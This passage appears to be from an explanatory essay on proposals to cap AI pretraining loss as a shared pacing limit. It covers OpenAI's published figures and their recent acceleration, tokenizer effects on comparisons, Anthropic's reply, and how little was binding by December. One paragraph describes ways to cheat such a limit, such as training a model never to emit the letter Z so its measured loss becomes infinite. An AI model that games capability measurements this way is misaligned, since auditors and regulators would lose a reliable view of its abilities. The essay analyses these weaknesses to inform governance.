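−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

A lower loss means better predictions, and usually a more capable model. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, hoping they would lead to shared limits. No developer would cross these limits until researchers had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading models' written reasoning.

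There may also be little time to agree. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined OpenAI's results for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at a loss between about 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI would cross that range in less than seven weeks at the new rate, compared with about 11 months at the old one.

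Companies can't yet compare their figures directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 97.5. If one company divides the passage into 130 tokens, its loss per token is 0.75. If the other divides it into 160, its loss per token is 0.61, and it seems much closer to the limit. Measuring the loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this problem.

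Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model trained never to use the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text that contained one, so its measured loss would be infinite however capable it was. Auditors would notice that trick, but might miss subtler ones. Better training methods could also build up while the limit was in force, ready to use when it ended. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but Pachocki did not say who that would be.

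On 4 December Anthropic published its own figures in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's proposal but argued that loss alone would not be enough. Loss measures only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone, and a limit on loss would not stop that.

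### How much was binding by December

By early December, none of these proposals had produced a binding limit on several companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had exchanged data but had not agreed on a number, a milestone or a judge. The White House Accord was voluntary. Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law that would let government or licensed testers block a model's training as well as its release. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve the next one, compared with the 14 days Anthropic had adopted for itself. Congress had not passed such a law, and Parekh notes that Amodei called Anthropic's own steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it does not limit training.

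Entering the field did put the labs in a better position to propose such limits. Only companies that train frontier models have loss figures to publish, and officials listen to people who can show them what the newest systems do. According to Parekh, the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft joined Altman and Musk in welcoming Amodei's September essay within hours. It is hard to dismiss a warning as ignorance when it comes from people who could build something and would rather not. Berg and Adamala had that advantage too, but they spoke up before they had a product or shareholders, so they could stop without losing much.

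The labs have much more to lose, and each new lab is another party that has to agree. They distrust each other, as Zarkesh complained, and they are so close that a few weeks can change who leads. Even without OpenAI and Anthropic, there would have been many possible defectors, since Google, Meta and the Chinese companies had the means to build such models. But OpenAI and Anthropic are now asking for an agreement that would have been easier to reach, though harder to justify, before they had products to sell.
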